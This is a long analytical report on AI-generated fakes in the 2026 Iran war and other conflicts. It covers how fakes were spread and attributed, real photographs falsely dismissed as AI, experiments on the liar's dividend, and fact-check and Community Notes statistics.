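For Iranian state outlets, the evidence of posting is solid because they posted under their own names. Besides the Tehran Times, Iran's embassy in Austria published a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag after the strike on a school in Minab, and Google's detector showed that it came from Google's AI. (The strike was real, and some people also called genuine photographs of the children's graves fake.)

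But whoever posts a fake did not necessarily make it. Prophecy Update's *Iran's disinformation campaign unravels* (2026), a blog's copy of an article, attributes the radar picture to an X account in Austria called "Legitimate Targets". The article gives no source for this and wrongly places February 2025 one month before the war, so the claim needs better support. It would fit the pattern of 2025, when Iranian outlets took fakes of Tel Aviv in ruins from strangers on TikTok.

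After the IRGC said it had attacked the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, fake AI images of the ship on fire spread widely. The US said the attack had failed. President Trump said he had called his generals to check whether the videos were real (Ward, 2026, *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media*).

Covert networks are harder to attribute. Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub identified about 60 accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky that it linked to the IRGC. They posed as Latina women in the Americas or as people from the British Isles, built an audience with posts about immigration or Scottish independence, and switched to pro-Iranian messages after 28 February (Tuquero, 2026). The clues included Farsi text, metadata pointing to Iran and coordinated posting. These are good evidence of who ran the accounts, but they don't show that the operators generated the AI visuals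 they shared.

Cyabra's evidence supports coordination better than it supports Iranian control. On 5 March the accounts it examined published 1,053 posts at 07:00 UTC and 1,191 more at 11:00, which ordinary users would be unlikely to do. One account posted seven videos, apparently from the same prompt, within a minute. Cyabra bases the link to Iran on similar stories and posting patterns in earlier Iranian campaigns, and on hashtags such as #israelterroriststate, which anyone hostile to Israel could use. It also describes a "sleeper" account that had posted humorous AI clips, switched abruptly to the war and got 17 million views, but a content farm following the news would do the same.

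Meta removed 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two Facebook pages belonging to an Iran-linked operation, but said in March that it had seen no new campaigns connected to this war and that such operations take time to set up. In June, an Israeli ministry reported dozens of fake Iranian accounts that exaggerated war damage, some of them posing as Israelis (Israel National News' *Iranian online accounts exposed for impersonating Israelis* (2026)). Israel is a party to the war, so the report deserves caution, as does any government's count of enemy propaganda.

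Money explains many of the other fakes, though it is unclear how many. X's head of product said that 99% of the accounts spreading such AI videos were trying to exploit its payments to creators. X has the payment data but has not published it, and the figure suits the company because it makes the problem one that its rule on suspending payments could solve. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher in Queensland, estimated for the BBC that X pays perhaps 8 to 12 dollars per million views by verified users. At that rate, a clip with ten million such views earns about 100 dollars. Graham calls the system "a money printer", but the payments seem small, and they go only to accounts that already have five million views in three months and a paid subscription. Posting fakes could still be profitable for someone who makes dozens of clips a day at almost no cost.

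Some people made fakes out of conviction. An X user who posted an AI picture of a mass funeral for the Minab children admitted that it was synthetic and said he meant it "symbolically". Others used the war in the quarrel between India and Pakistan. The Quint found deepfakes in which India's prime minister and senior ministers took Israel's side, several of them posted by accounts based in Pakistan. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS told Tuquero that she could not tell whether accounts using AI to spread the Iranian government's stories were sympathisers or contractors.

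### Fakes that favoured Israel and the United States

Most of the AI fakes favoured Iran, according to Cyabra. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tracked 50 false claims in the first 25 days of the war, some made with AI and some without, and found that most of these also favoured Iran. Only a small portion of them came from Iranian state media. Marc Owen Jones of Northwestern University in Qatar thinks the pictures of burning Gulf cities may have been meant to make Gulf governments press for de-escalation.

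Fakes on the other side mostly humiliated Iran's rulers. Factnameh examined two AI videos. One showed a Revolutionary Guard hurrying his family into a car whose licence plate had the wrong format. The other showed masked men who had supposedly fled to Afghanistan, holding up passports full of unreadable characters. EDMO reported pictures of Iranian officials disguised in women's clothes. A widely shared image of Khamenei's body under rubble carried Google's watermark. His death was real, but nobody had released a credible picture of it.

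There were also invented military successes. Dale describes a video of Iranian bases blowing up in which three of the clips appeared to be AI and the fourth was real but a year old. The Israeli prime minister's official account used AI more openly in one respect, since the speaker was plainly Benjamin Netanyahu. In a 72-second video he appeared to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he does not speak, and urged them to "take to the streets". The Spanish broadcaster RTVE found that the pictures were real and the voice was AI-generated. (Weeks later, his enemies were claiming that genuine videos of him were AI.)

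Nobody has published a count of these fakes that would allow a fair comparison. One reason for the imbalance may be that the US military had real strike footage, some of which it published on 1 March. Within hours, accounts claimed that the planes in the footage were decoys painted on the ground, and an AI-generated satellite picture with meaningless coordinates appeared in support of that claim.

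### Real events in altered pictures

On 2 March Kuwait mistakenly shot down three American warplanes. A sharp image of a kneeling US pilot facing a local man then spread, and some media outlets published it. The pilot seemed to have only four fingers on each hand.

*AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, 2026) describes how AFP's fact-checkers examined an image of a pilot. It carried Google's watermark, which would normally suggest a fake. But a video showed the same scene, satellite pictures confirmed the location, and an earlier copy on Telegram was identical except that it was blurry. Someone had apparently used AI to sharpen a real photograph, and the software had made up the details of the pilot's face and given him the wrong number of fingers.

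The changes to a picture of a fire near Erbil airport in Iraq were less innocent. The original showed a much smaller fire and a thinner column of smoke. The altered picture showed a real event in the right place but exaggerated the damage, which is usually what people want to know about.

A watermark detector gives the same result for the images of the pilot and the Erbil fire as for a wholly invented scene, because it only shows that Google's AI was used to make or edit the image. Atkinson reported an image of a burning ammunition depot at a US base in Erbil and called it AI-generated because of its hidden watermark. It may be the same picture that AFP traced to a real fire. If so, the two fact-checkers classified it differently, Atkinson as a fabrication and AFP as an enhancement.

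Enhancement can also change the meaning of a picture without anyone intending it. After federal immigration agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, somebody used AI to sharpen a frame from a genuine video. Pretti was holding a phone, but some people saw a weapon in the sharpened version.

### How doubtful photographs reached German newspapers

Der Spiegel removed several pictures from its Iran coverage that were very likely AI-generated. According to The Decoder, they came from an agency called SalamPix, not from social media. The French agency Abaca Press passed them on, and they ended up in the databases from which German picture editors choose. Die Zeit, the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Stern and the broadcaster WDR were among the other outlets affected.

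An Iranian photographer admitted that he had fed images from an IRGC platform into this supply chain without labelling them. His admission does not establish who generated the images or whether he knew that AI was involved.

This makes publication by news organisations a less reliable sign that a picture is real. When AFP exposed the picture of a man leading children out of the rubble in Gaza, one clue was that no news organisation with photographers in the region had published it. The Iranian pictures came with an agency's name attached, and each buyer could assume that the previous one had checked them. Iran's restrictions probably made that assumption more tempting. The authorities had forbidden people to film strikes or their aftermath and had cut off the international internet, so editors who wanted pictures from inside the country depended on a few licensed photographers.

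These pictures were far fewer than the fakes on TikTok, but they reached readers who had turned to established news outlets, as experts such as Hany Farid recommend.

### After April

Almost every count of AI fakes in this war stops in March, but individual cases continued. On 8 and 9 April, as the ceasefire began, people shared a fake aerial picture showing an American base in Kuwait in ruins and still burning. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* found Google's watermark in it.

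*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), published in July, examines how AI helps people deny atrocities, and concerns real evidence more than the volume of fakes. In October, OpenAI reported that Iranian operators had used its tools to create fake journalists and place anti-American and anti-Israeli articles in media around the world (The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI*). That campaign mainly used text.

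No newsroom seems to have repeated the March counts after fighting resumed in July, so it is unclear whether AI fakes became more common or peaked in the first weeks because of novelty and huge demand for news. The best later example is a video that combined fake content with real clips from Lebanon and Gaza, which Full Fact examined on 5 October in *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026).

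## Real photographs dismissed as AI-generated

Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph of a war crime can claim that AI made it. In 2018, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the advantage of making such claims the liar's dividend. The claim can work even if nobody has faked an image of the event, as long as the audience knows that fakes exist.

Suppose a video shows soldiers shooting prisoners, and their commander calls it AI-generated. His supporters have an excuse to keep supporting him, and neutral viewers may decide they can't tell whether it's real, which also helps him. He may benefit in court even if the judges don't believe him, according to *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on the International Criminal Court. Prosecutors would presumably need time and expert help to prove the video is real.

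In the best documented cases from recent wars, the people who called real photographs AI-generated were mostly onlookers rather than commanders with something to hide, and many of them seem to have believed what they wrote. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026), a study of Sudan's civil war, uses the term "perceived deepfakes" for real material that an audience rejects as AI-generated.

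### The burned body of October 2023

On the morning of 12 October 2023, the American commentator Ben Shapiro reposted a photograph of a small charred body, which Netanyahu's office had published as a picture of a baby killed by Hamas. That afternoon the anti-Israeli influencer Jackson Hinkle posted a screenshot of a free detection tool, AI or Not, rating the picture as AI-generated. His post got more than 21 million views before it disappeared, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (2023).

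Hany Farid examined the picture for 404 Media and found no sign of AI. A table leg and a screw had the straight, regular edges that generators of the time usually got wrong, and the shadows were consistent. He could not say what the photograph showed, or even whether the object was a person, so his analysis does not confirm the Israeli caption. The company behind AI or Not later changed its result to "inconclusive", and DW's *AI fakes in Israel's war against Hamas* (2023) found that the tool no longer rated the picture as AI.

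Community Notes contributors made the same kind of mistake as Hinkle. Poynter reported on 19 October that a note had wrongly described a graphic image from the war as AI-generated and had since vanished. Poynter did not identify the image, but it may well have been this photograph, because contributors were arguing about it. Birdwatch (2023), an archive of notes, includes one from the evening of 12 October whose writer defended the photograph as real and warned that AI detectors often disagree. Four days later, Atienza (2023) also rejected the accusation in *Post Falsely Claim Image Of Burned Israeli Child Are AI Generated*.

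Many people had a reason for doubt unrelated to AI. Israeli officials, President Biden and several news outlets had said that Hamas beheaded 40 babies. 404 Media reported that no evidence had appeared and that the White House had withdrawn the statement. People who had just seen this happen were likely to distrust the next picture from the same source.

### Accusations against both sides

Other people dismissed the 7 October attacks altogether. ISD found a post that called the evidence "all made up" and demanded proof that wasn't AI-generated. Users also repeated a Hamas representative's claim that pictures of the group's alleged crimes were "probably AI". The representative's claim is an example of the liar's dividend in the strict sense, because it came from the accused organisation.

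People also dismissed real footage of Palestinians as AI-generated. A user commenting on authentic footage of casualties in the Nuseirat refugee camp wrote that the videos were probably AI and that Palestinians were "pretending to be massacred". Some people claimed that a news conference by the director of a bombed Gaza hospital was AI-generated, although several crews had filmed it from different angles.

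Unknown people used AI to discredit a real photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital by giving him a third leg. The altered picture began to circulate in April 2024, and others shared it as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. An investigator, Tal Hagin, found the original, but the altered version kept circulating, according to Alimardani and Rigot.

ISD's study has the best available count of such accusations. Among posts from October 2023 that discussed a specific authentic picture or video, 62% falsely called it AI-generated. People who accepted a photograph usually had no reason to mention AI and so would not be in the sample, which means the figure doesn't show that most people doubted real pictures. ISD doesn't state how many posts the 62% is based on.

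About a quarter of all posts in the study accused a group or political camp of posting mostly or only AI content. Verifying one photograph can't refute that accusation. ISD noticed that some people had started writing "this isn't AI" when they posted graphic pictures.

### Saeed Ismail's blanket

In May 2025 Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old displaced from northern Gaza, posted a photograph of himself on the social network Bluesky to raise money for his family's food. His blanket had the words "pealistic" and "spfcation" woven into it. Rev. Howard Arson, an anonymous user with more than 20,000 followers, took these for the garbled text that image generators produce, and many people concluded that Ismail did not exist.

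The blanket was real. Ismail said his mother had bought it at a market before the war, and cheap textiles often carry nonsense English as decoration. He posted more photographs and a video of the blanket, but the accusations continued. Gizmodo's *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* describes how its reporter checked his identity card and spoke to him on a video call in which he walked around the room and showed the view from his window. The fundraising site GoFundMe had also verified his campaign.

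People made a similar accusation about a photograph of Sahar AlAjrami in the rubble with two of her children. They argued about her sandals, which had a panda's head and the words "HAPPY LUCKY rlorE DNUI" on them. Arson, who had thought this picture fake too, found the same sandals in a Libyan shop's advertisement from June 2022. AlAjrami's ten-year-old son was sitting beside her with his leg in a cast. She said an Israeli drone had shot him in the foot.

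The case doesn't fit the usual account of the liar's dividend because Arson wasn't covering anything up. He told Gizmodo that his country was helping Israel flatten Gaza, and he seems to have worried mainly about scams, which do exist. He removed the accusation but remained doubtful about Ismail. He suspected that seeing so many synthetic pictures had led him to expect half of everything to be fake. Ismail may have lost donations as a result, though nobody has calculated how much.

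That month, critics of the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which Israel and the United States backed, also mistakenly called a video of cheering crowds at one of its aid sites AI-generated. Farid found no sign that it was. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the footage was real but gave a deceptive impression of an operation where people were being killed while seeking food.

### The graves at Minab

On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some accounts belonging to the Iranian opposition abroad called it AI-generated, but journalists confirmed that it was real.

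These accounts were hostile to the Iranian government, which has a long record of denying its own violence and calling the evidence foreign propaganda. Alimardani and Rigot wrote that the roles were now reversed, and that the bereaved families suffered for it. The government had also made the denial easier when its embassy in Austria posted the AI-generated picture of a bloodstained schoolbag. Alimardani told Tuquero (2026) that exposing such fakes gave "ammunition" to people who denied the bombing.

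Another fake, an AI picture of a mass funeral, came from outside the government. The person who posted it called it symbolic. Full Fact pointed out that it did not match the photographs of graves that state media had released. Anyone who saw both the fake funeral and the real graves could easily have dismissed both.

Some people denied the strike without mentioning AI. DW refuted a viral post claiming that genuine video from the school showed an attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. Grok made a similar mistake when users asked it about footage of the school. The denials do not seem to have affected investigators. CBS News reported on 9 March that an early American assessment had found the United States "likely" responsible.

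### Netanyahu, dead on video

By 11 March 2026, X users were sharing a video that supposedly showed Netanyahu's fate, in which workers merged into each other and one vanished. Netanyahu gave a video briefing the next day. People enlarged a frame, counted six fingers on his right hand and concluded that the briefing was a deepfake. IBTimes UK's *Benjamin Netanyahu Is Dead Rumours Explained* (2026) reports that a frame-by-frame review found five fingers throughout.

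People also shared a screenshot of a post in which Netanyahu's office supposedly called rumours about his status "UNCONFIRMED". PolitiFact found only one version of the screenshot and no news organisation that had reported the post. On 15 March Netanyahu released a video from a café near Jerusalem, where he joked about his death and held up both hands to show five fingers on each. The next day he released another video, in which he chatted and posed for pictures outdoors. The café video "spectacularly backfired", according to BOOM (2026), because people who already expected deepfakes searched it for mistakes too.

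EDMO listed the claim that Netanyahu was dead and that Israel's videos of him were AI-generated among the four most widely circulated false stories in the EU that month. The ranking is based on reports from fact-checkers, so it doesn't show how many people believed the story. In this case, doubt about real footage benefited Netanyahu's enemies, while he tried to prove that a video was real. His official account had recently published a video of him with an AI-generated Farsi voice, which probably made his real videos easier to doubt, though nobody has shown that it fed the rumour.

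Another rumour claimed that he was alive and had fled to Germany. After his government's aeroplane landed in Berlin, a TikTok video presented real flight data as proof, and it got over two million views. DW debunked the video. People apparently wanted him gone and used whatever evidence they could find.

A similar rumour spread in Sudan three years earlier. Soon after the civil war began in April 2023, supporters of the army falsely claimed that the rival commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, was dead. They said that new videos of him were AI-generated or showed a twin or a humanoid robot. The Sudanese fact-checkers at Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him since the rumour. Mohamed reports that 52.6% believed the video was real, while 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure. Some of the doubters may have suspected a double instead of AI.

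### Did Iranians doubt the strikes of June 2025?

Alimardani and Rigot claim that this kind of doubt put lives at risk during the twelve-day war in June 2025. They write that parts of the Iranian population assumed their government was exaggerating or inventing civilian deaths until they saw the consequences themselves, and that Iranians treated Israeli warnings of strikes as suspect by default.

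The source cited for the doubts about deaths is Alimardani and Gregory, who rely mainly on a WhatsApp message to WITNESS from one man in the Sattar Khan district of Tehran. He wrote that "Israel has nothing to do with us". He was in more danger than he thought. Israeli strikes had killed a 23-year-old poet, Parnia Abbasi, and her family in the same district a few days earlier, and the human rights group HRANA estimated that at least 417 civilians had died by 25 June.

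But he doesn't mention any picture or any suspicion of AI in his messages. He had just come through a near-total internet blackout, during which, according to Alimardani and Gregory, state news played down the damage rather than exaggerating the deaths, and urged people to carry on as usual. Israel, meanwhile, was describing its strikes as precise. He seems to have believed reassuring propaganda rather than rejected true reports as fake.

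The evidence about warnings is also thin. Amnesty International called them "sinister and fear-inducing", and Alimardani and Rigot say that some were vague or came in the middle of the night. Such warnings could cause confusion, but these accounts don't show how many people disbelieved them, or whether anyone stayed in a dangerous place as a result. Alimardani and Rigot also mention AI-generated emergency alerts, but give no example or number.

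There is better evidence that people doubted real pictures. Factnameh found users who claimed that a photograph of a corpse in the rubble in Tehran was from Syria. It also reported that many people online dismissed an authentic video of a strike on a busy Tehran street as AI-generated. This is probably the security-camera recording from the Tajrish neighbourhood that Alimardani and Gregory discuss. Some detection tools and experts in a network run by WITNESS found signs of AI in it, while Farid and BBC Verify found nothing conclusive. Nobody disputes that the strike took place. Since specialists disagreed about the video, ordinary viewers had some reason to doubt it.

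### Experiments on crying "fake"

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling real scandals fake. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Each participant either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, said something insensitive or embarrassing.

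The researchers then randomly assigned participants to different responses from the politician. In most of the experiments, some participants saw no response. Others read an invented statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation or the video a deepfake. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents. Participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

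False claims raised support for politicians when the reports against them were written. Support rose by an average of 0.17 standard deviations when the politician appealed to uncertainty and 0.21 when the politician attacked opponents. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and political psychologists regard 0.2 as a medium effect. In the first experiment, 44% of participants opposed a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% for one who made a false claim. The claims even won over some supporters of the other party.

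Falsely calling a real video a deepfake mostly failed to raise support. The researchers tested both versions of the lie in two experiments, and only one of the four comparisons showed a gain. In November 2022, the version that attacked opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The midterm elections had just taken place, and more participants had heard of deepfakes than in the 2021 experiment, but the study can't show whether either fact mattered. The wording may also have weakened the lie, because "this is a deepfake" implies that somebody made the effort to create one.

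It is less clear that the lie worked by changing what people believed. Three experiments found no significant effect on belief in the scandal. A fourth asked a clearer question. When the politician stayed silent, 44% of participants believed he had made the remark, compared with about 35% when he called the report false. Trust in the media was no lower when he called the report false than when he stayed silent. *Cry Fake News and Gain Support*, a short summary of the research, adds that fact-checking can eliminate the politician's gain in support.

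A newer experiment found a large effect for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed a German sample of 182 people, mostly students, real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Some then read an apology and others a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the false claim rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07, while those who read the apology rated it at 2.97 and 3.01.

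The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so part of this gap may come from the apology, which confirms that the politician was drunk at work. People who read the lie were more inclined to think the video was manipulated, but by the researchers' own analysis, that shift accounted for only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings. The experiment took place in early 2024, when deepfakes were more familiar than in 2022, so its results may also reflect a real change in how much people trust video.

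No published experiment seems to have tested such claims with war images. The two existing studies may not apply to war, because they concern politicians defending themselves, whereas in war strangers often dismiss pictures of unnamed victims. Neither tested still photographs. Viewers of war pictures may also have much stronger loyalties than Americans reading about a retired politician's remarks.

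In July 2023, during the war in Sudan, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that an authentic leaked recording of his conversation with two others was AI-generated. Mohamed analysed 105 of the most-liked comments on his post and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of his statement and 1.9% trusted it. Some commenters pointed out that a satnav was audible in the background and that voices overlapped, which they thought AI could not yet imitate. Others simply thought he was a liar. Because the sample came from the most-liked comments, it may understate how many people believed him.

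### AI or older distrust?

Nobody can say what share of real war pictures people have wrongly called AI-generated, because there is no list of the undisputed ones. ISD counted accusations in a set of posts about Gaza, and an earlier study did the same for tweets about Ukraine, but those counts can't be compared to show a rise from one war to the next.

Much of the denial would have happened without AI. People who said that the Minab video came from Peshawar or that Hemedti had a twin gave the kinds of explanations people used before AI. Spain's foreign minister dismissed photographs of police violence in Catalonia as fake in 2017, when image generators were still poor. Schiff and colleagues found that a claim of misinformation did 0.06 standard deviations better than a plain denial, a difference small enough to be chance.

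In Sudan, politics seems to have influenced commenters more than the technology did, even when the recording really was fake. Mohamed studied 106 comments on a post with an AI-generated recording of the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, supposedly planning attacks on civilians. Most commenters (82.1%) rejected the post, but only 10.3% of the reasons they gave concerned AI. The most common reason, at 37%, was distrust of the person who had posted it. Some commenters accepted the recording as real and defended what the general seemed to say in it.

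AI does make real pictures harder to defend. If someone claims that a video from Minab shows Peshawar, a fact-checker can look for the Peshawar footage and compare the two. A claim that AI made the video leaves no other footage to look for, so the defender has to show where the video came from. Ismail could do this only because he was alive, had a phone connection and still owned the blanket.

His case is also the best evidence that AI can create distrust where there was little before. His accuser sympathised with Gaza, and a few years earlier a misspelling on a blanket would not have made him suspicious. The people who dismissed the photographs of the burned body and the Minab graves had already taken a side. AI gave them a convenient argument and, for the burned body, a screenshot that looked like proof.

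A rule that stopped generators from depicting real wars would therefore not prevent most of these accusations, since hardly any of them depended on a fake of the same event. It could remove some of the material that deniers use, though. In April 2026, for example, the pro-Israel commentator Eyal Yakoby posted an AI-generated picture of bloody streets in Tehran as evidence of the government's massacres of protesters in January. The massacres were real, and people inside Iran had taken great risks to record them. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the fake helped the government cast suspicion on all the evidence, though they don't cite an official who used it that way.

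## How common AI images are among war fakes, and how far they travel

It is hard to judge how much AI matters from a count of AI fakes alone. The New York Times found more than 110 of them in the first two weeks of the 2026 Iran war, but nobody counted the old videos that were miscaptioned in the same period. Two large collections include both kinds of fake: the monthly totals that European fact-checkers report to EDMO, and the notes that contributors write on X. Both also cover false claims about other subjects, such as vaccines, migrants and football, so they are only indirect evidence about war.

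### Fact-checks in Europe

From its monthly questionnaire, EDMO reports how many articles fact-checkers published, how many concerned each major topic, and how many dealt with content that somebody had made or altered with AI. These are the totals for eight months of the year to September 2026:

| Month | All fact-check articles | Articles on AI content | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
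| November 2025 | 1,486 | 205 | 14% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| April 2026 | 1,644 | 236 | 14% |
| May 2026 | 1,558 | about 170 | about 11% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

The AI figures for May are estimates based on two EDMO publications. *Hantavirus Disinformation Rekindles COVID and Vaccines Conspiracy Theories* (2026) gives the total number of articles, and *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) puts June's AI share four points above May's.

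In November 2023 the share was about 4%. EDMO's *AI-Generated Disinformation Hits a New Record in October as Information Integrity Crumbles* (2025) reported a record 12%, which was surpassed a month later. The highest figure in the table is for March 2026, the first full month of the Iran war. The share then fell for two months and rose again in June and July, according to the Portuguese broadcaster RTP's *IA volta a ser muito utilizada para desinformar* (2026). It dropped in August and was back at 15% in September.

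The Iran war probably explains much of the March peak, but not the level since then. European fact-checkers published 665 articles about that war in March, 44 in May and 18 in June. The AI share still rose in June. EDMO thinks the likely reason was the football World Cup, which started a trend for AI videos of women in the stands, many of them sexualised.

EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) reports that 235 articles dealt with AI in September, while 168 dealt with the wars in Ukraine and Iran and the crisis in Palestine. At least 67 of the AI articles therefore had nothing to do with these wars, and the true number is probably much higher. Their subjects included fake floods in Nepal and a fake crowd of Indians arriving at Zagreb airport. Still, pictures and videos of Ukrainians being dragged off to the front, some of them AI-generated, were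 among the five most widely circulated false stories in Europe.

EDMO's monthly totals do not show how many articles were about both AI and a particular war, but they allow a rough estimate for March. If AI made up 14% of the 1,025 articles that were not about the Iran war, the same share as for all articles in April, then about 147 of them were about AI. That leaves about 191 AI articles about the war, or 29% of the 665 war articles. Using May's 11% gives about a third, and using December's 16% gives about a quarter. Hungary's election also produced AI fakes in March, which would make the war's share smaller. So about a quarter of European fact-checks about the war probably concerned AI content, compared with the nearly half that The Quint reported in India.

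The same totals include one of the few measurements from after the ceasefire broke down in July 2026. European fact-checkers published 17 articles about the Iran war that September. Even if all 17 were about AI fakes, that is far fewer than the hundreds of articles in March. Either people were making and sharing far fewer fakes about the war, or European fact-checkers had largely stopped looking for them.

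### What a fact-check count leaves out

Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that are popular, harmful or possible to disprove, and the mix may change as the tools change. An article is quick to write if a detector finds Google's watermark in a picture, while tracing an old clip to its original can take much longer. AI fakes could therefore make up a growing share of fact-check articles without making up a growing share of fakes. The opposite could also happen if better generators produce fakes that nobody manages to expose.

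EDMO also counts articles, so one clip can be counted several times. The total includes cloned voices and altered speech, such as a June example in which someone had inserted racist remarks into a football commentary. The group of organisations that answer the questionnaire also changes, with 32 in October 2025, 38 in December and 35 the following September.

Another problem is that the number of articles depends on how many fact-checkers there are and how fast they write. They published 1,690 articles in March 2026, when a major war had just started, and 1,722 in October 2025. The total hardly changes with the number of fakes in circulation, so an article about an AI fake usually replaces one about something else. The AI share therefore most directly measures how fact-checkers spent their time.

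A different sample can give a very different figure. ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), which draws on fact-checks from around the world, classed 94 of 379 claims from May 2026 (25%) as involving AI, compared with about 11% in EDMO's figures for the same month. EDMO's series is the better guide to the trend because ImageWhisperer's sample is small and shrank by more than half from the previous period. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of the AI share of false claims in general.

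### Three counts from Community Notes

X publishes all its Community Notes data, and three studies have used it to count AI content. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, counted posts with a Helpful note. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, built the CONVEX dataset from notes about pictures and videos. Brookings counted notes containing AI-related words.

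| Study | What it counted | Which notes | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drolsbach and colleagues | 82,076 posts | Helpful notes only, on any kind of post | January 2023 to January 2025 | 7.3% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | 66,135 image and 86,131 video entries | All notes that call a post misleading and refer to an image or video | January 2021 to January 2026 | 16.3% of images, 12.8% of videos |
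| Brookings | Notes | All notes | Early 2026 | 7% to 8% mention AI |

The shares differ partly because they are measured over different sets of posts. Nearly a third of the non-AI posts in the study by Drolsbach and colleagues had no image or video. Without those posts, AI's share is about 9% both among posts with images and among posts with videos. The study's data also ends in January 2025, before generators improved rapidly that year. CONVEX includes 2025, when tools such as Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1 came out, and its notes are specifically about the image or video.

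CONVEX's AI shares are averages over several years, and the recent shares are probably higher. The dataset contains 1,524 AI-generated images from 2023, 3,822 from 2024 and 5,520 from 2025. Part of that increase comes from the growth of Community Notes, but Chrysidis and colleagues also found that the volume of AI content rose fastest towards the end, especially for video. Each entry pairs a post with a note, so a post with three notes counts three times. AI posts receive slightly fewer notes each than other posts, so counting each post once would raise the AI shares a little, to about 17% of images and 15% of videos.

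Even so, miscaptioned material was far more common, making up 60% of the image entries and 76% of the video entries. Contributors flagged about six real videos with false captions for every AI video.

### Can the labels be trusted?

Drolsbach and colleagues had 150,000 notes to sort, so they relied mostly on software. They gave the text of each note to Gemma 3, a Google language model, and asked whether the note referred to AI-generated content. They counted a post as AI if at least one Helpful note on it did. The definition covers text and audio as well as pictures, and about 13% of the AI posts had no picture or video attached.

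Chrysidis and colleagues searched each note for phrases such as "AI-generated" or "reused photo", and also asked Gemma 3 to classify the entry from the post, picture and note together. Where the two results differed, they asked Gemma 3 again, this time giving it the keyword result, and took the majority of the three answers. They then checked 600 entries by hand and agreed with the software on 91% of AI images and 87% of AI videos.

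That is good enough for a rough share, but both methods depend on what contributors wrote. If a note wrongly calls a real photograph AI-generated, as one apparently did in October 2023 during the Gaza war, the software may well label it the same way. CONVEX is more prone to this error because it includes notes that other contributors never rated Helpful. Drolsbach and colleagues used only Helpful notes, which removes many false accusations but also every fake that raters could not agree about.

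The Brookings count is the simplest and the easiest to criticise. Its search terms include "bot" and "palm", which is the name of an old Google language model but could also match notes about palm trees. They don't include Grok or Sora, which are among the systems that contributors mention most, according to CONVEX. Many notes that name Grok or Sora will also contain "AI", so the omission may not change the count much.

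In CONVEX, a keyword count misses more AI fakes than it wrongly includes. About 40% of the notes on AI images, and 47% of those on AI videos, did not explicitly mention AI. Contributors instead pointed to errors such as a wrong building or an impossible shadow, or linked to a news report. But 2% to 3% of the notes on miscaptioned and edited images did mention AI. There are many more of those images, so about a fifth of the image notes that mention AI are about other kinds of image. Overall, about 12% of image notes mention AI, while the researchers classed 16% as AI content.

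Brookings found that the share of notes mentioning AI rose from 1.5% around the American election of 2024 to 7% or 8% in early 2026, which is too large a rise for a few bad search terms to explain. But X began letting AI write notes during that period, and the people writing notes may also have become quicker to suspect AI. The Iran war was not the only cause, since mentions of AI had already been climbing for about two months before it, with surges after the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney and after violence by immigration agents in Minnesota. The figure of more than 5,000 notes since the start of the war includes notes on every subject.

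### Do AI fakes get more views?

The posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied had more than 168 billion views, about two million each on average. AI posts averaged 40% more views than the others, roughly 2.8 million against 2 million. They were 7% of the misleading posts but got about 10% of the views, even though the accounts that posted them had fewer followers, about 596,000 on average against 882,000.

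Some of the gap has little to do with AI. Of the AI posts, 19% were about entertainment, compared with 10% of the rest, and more of them had a picture or video. The researchers therefore fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates how strongly one feature goes with more views while holding the other features constant. They allowed for topic, tone, type of media, the month, and the author's followers, account age and verified status, among other things. The AI advantage then shrank:

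| | Simple average | With other features held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Views | +40% | +12% |
| Reposts | +17% | +16% |
| Likes | +48% | +19% |

The simple average column shows how far AI fakes travelled. The other column comes closer to estimating what would change if the same person posted an AI fake instead of another misleading post on the same topic, but it can't fully establish that because the researchers observed posts rather than running an experiment. A picture may spread because it is spectacular, and generators make spectacular pictures easy to produce.

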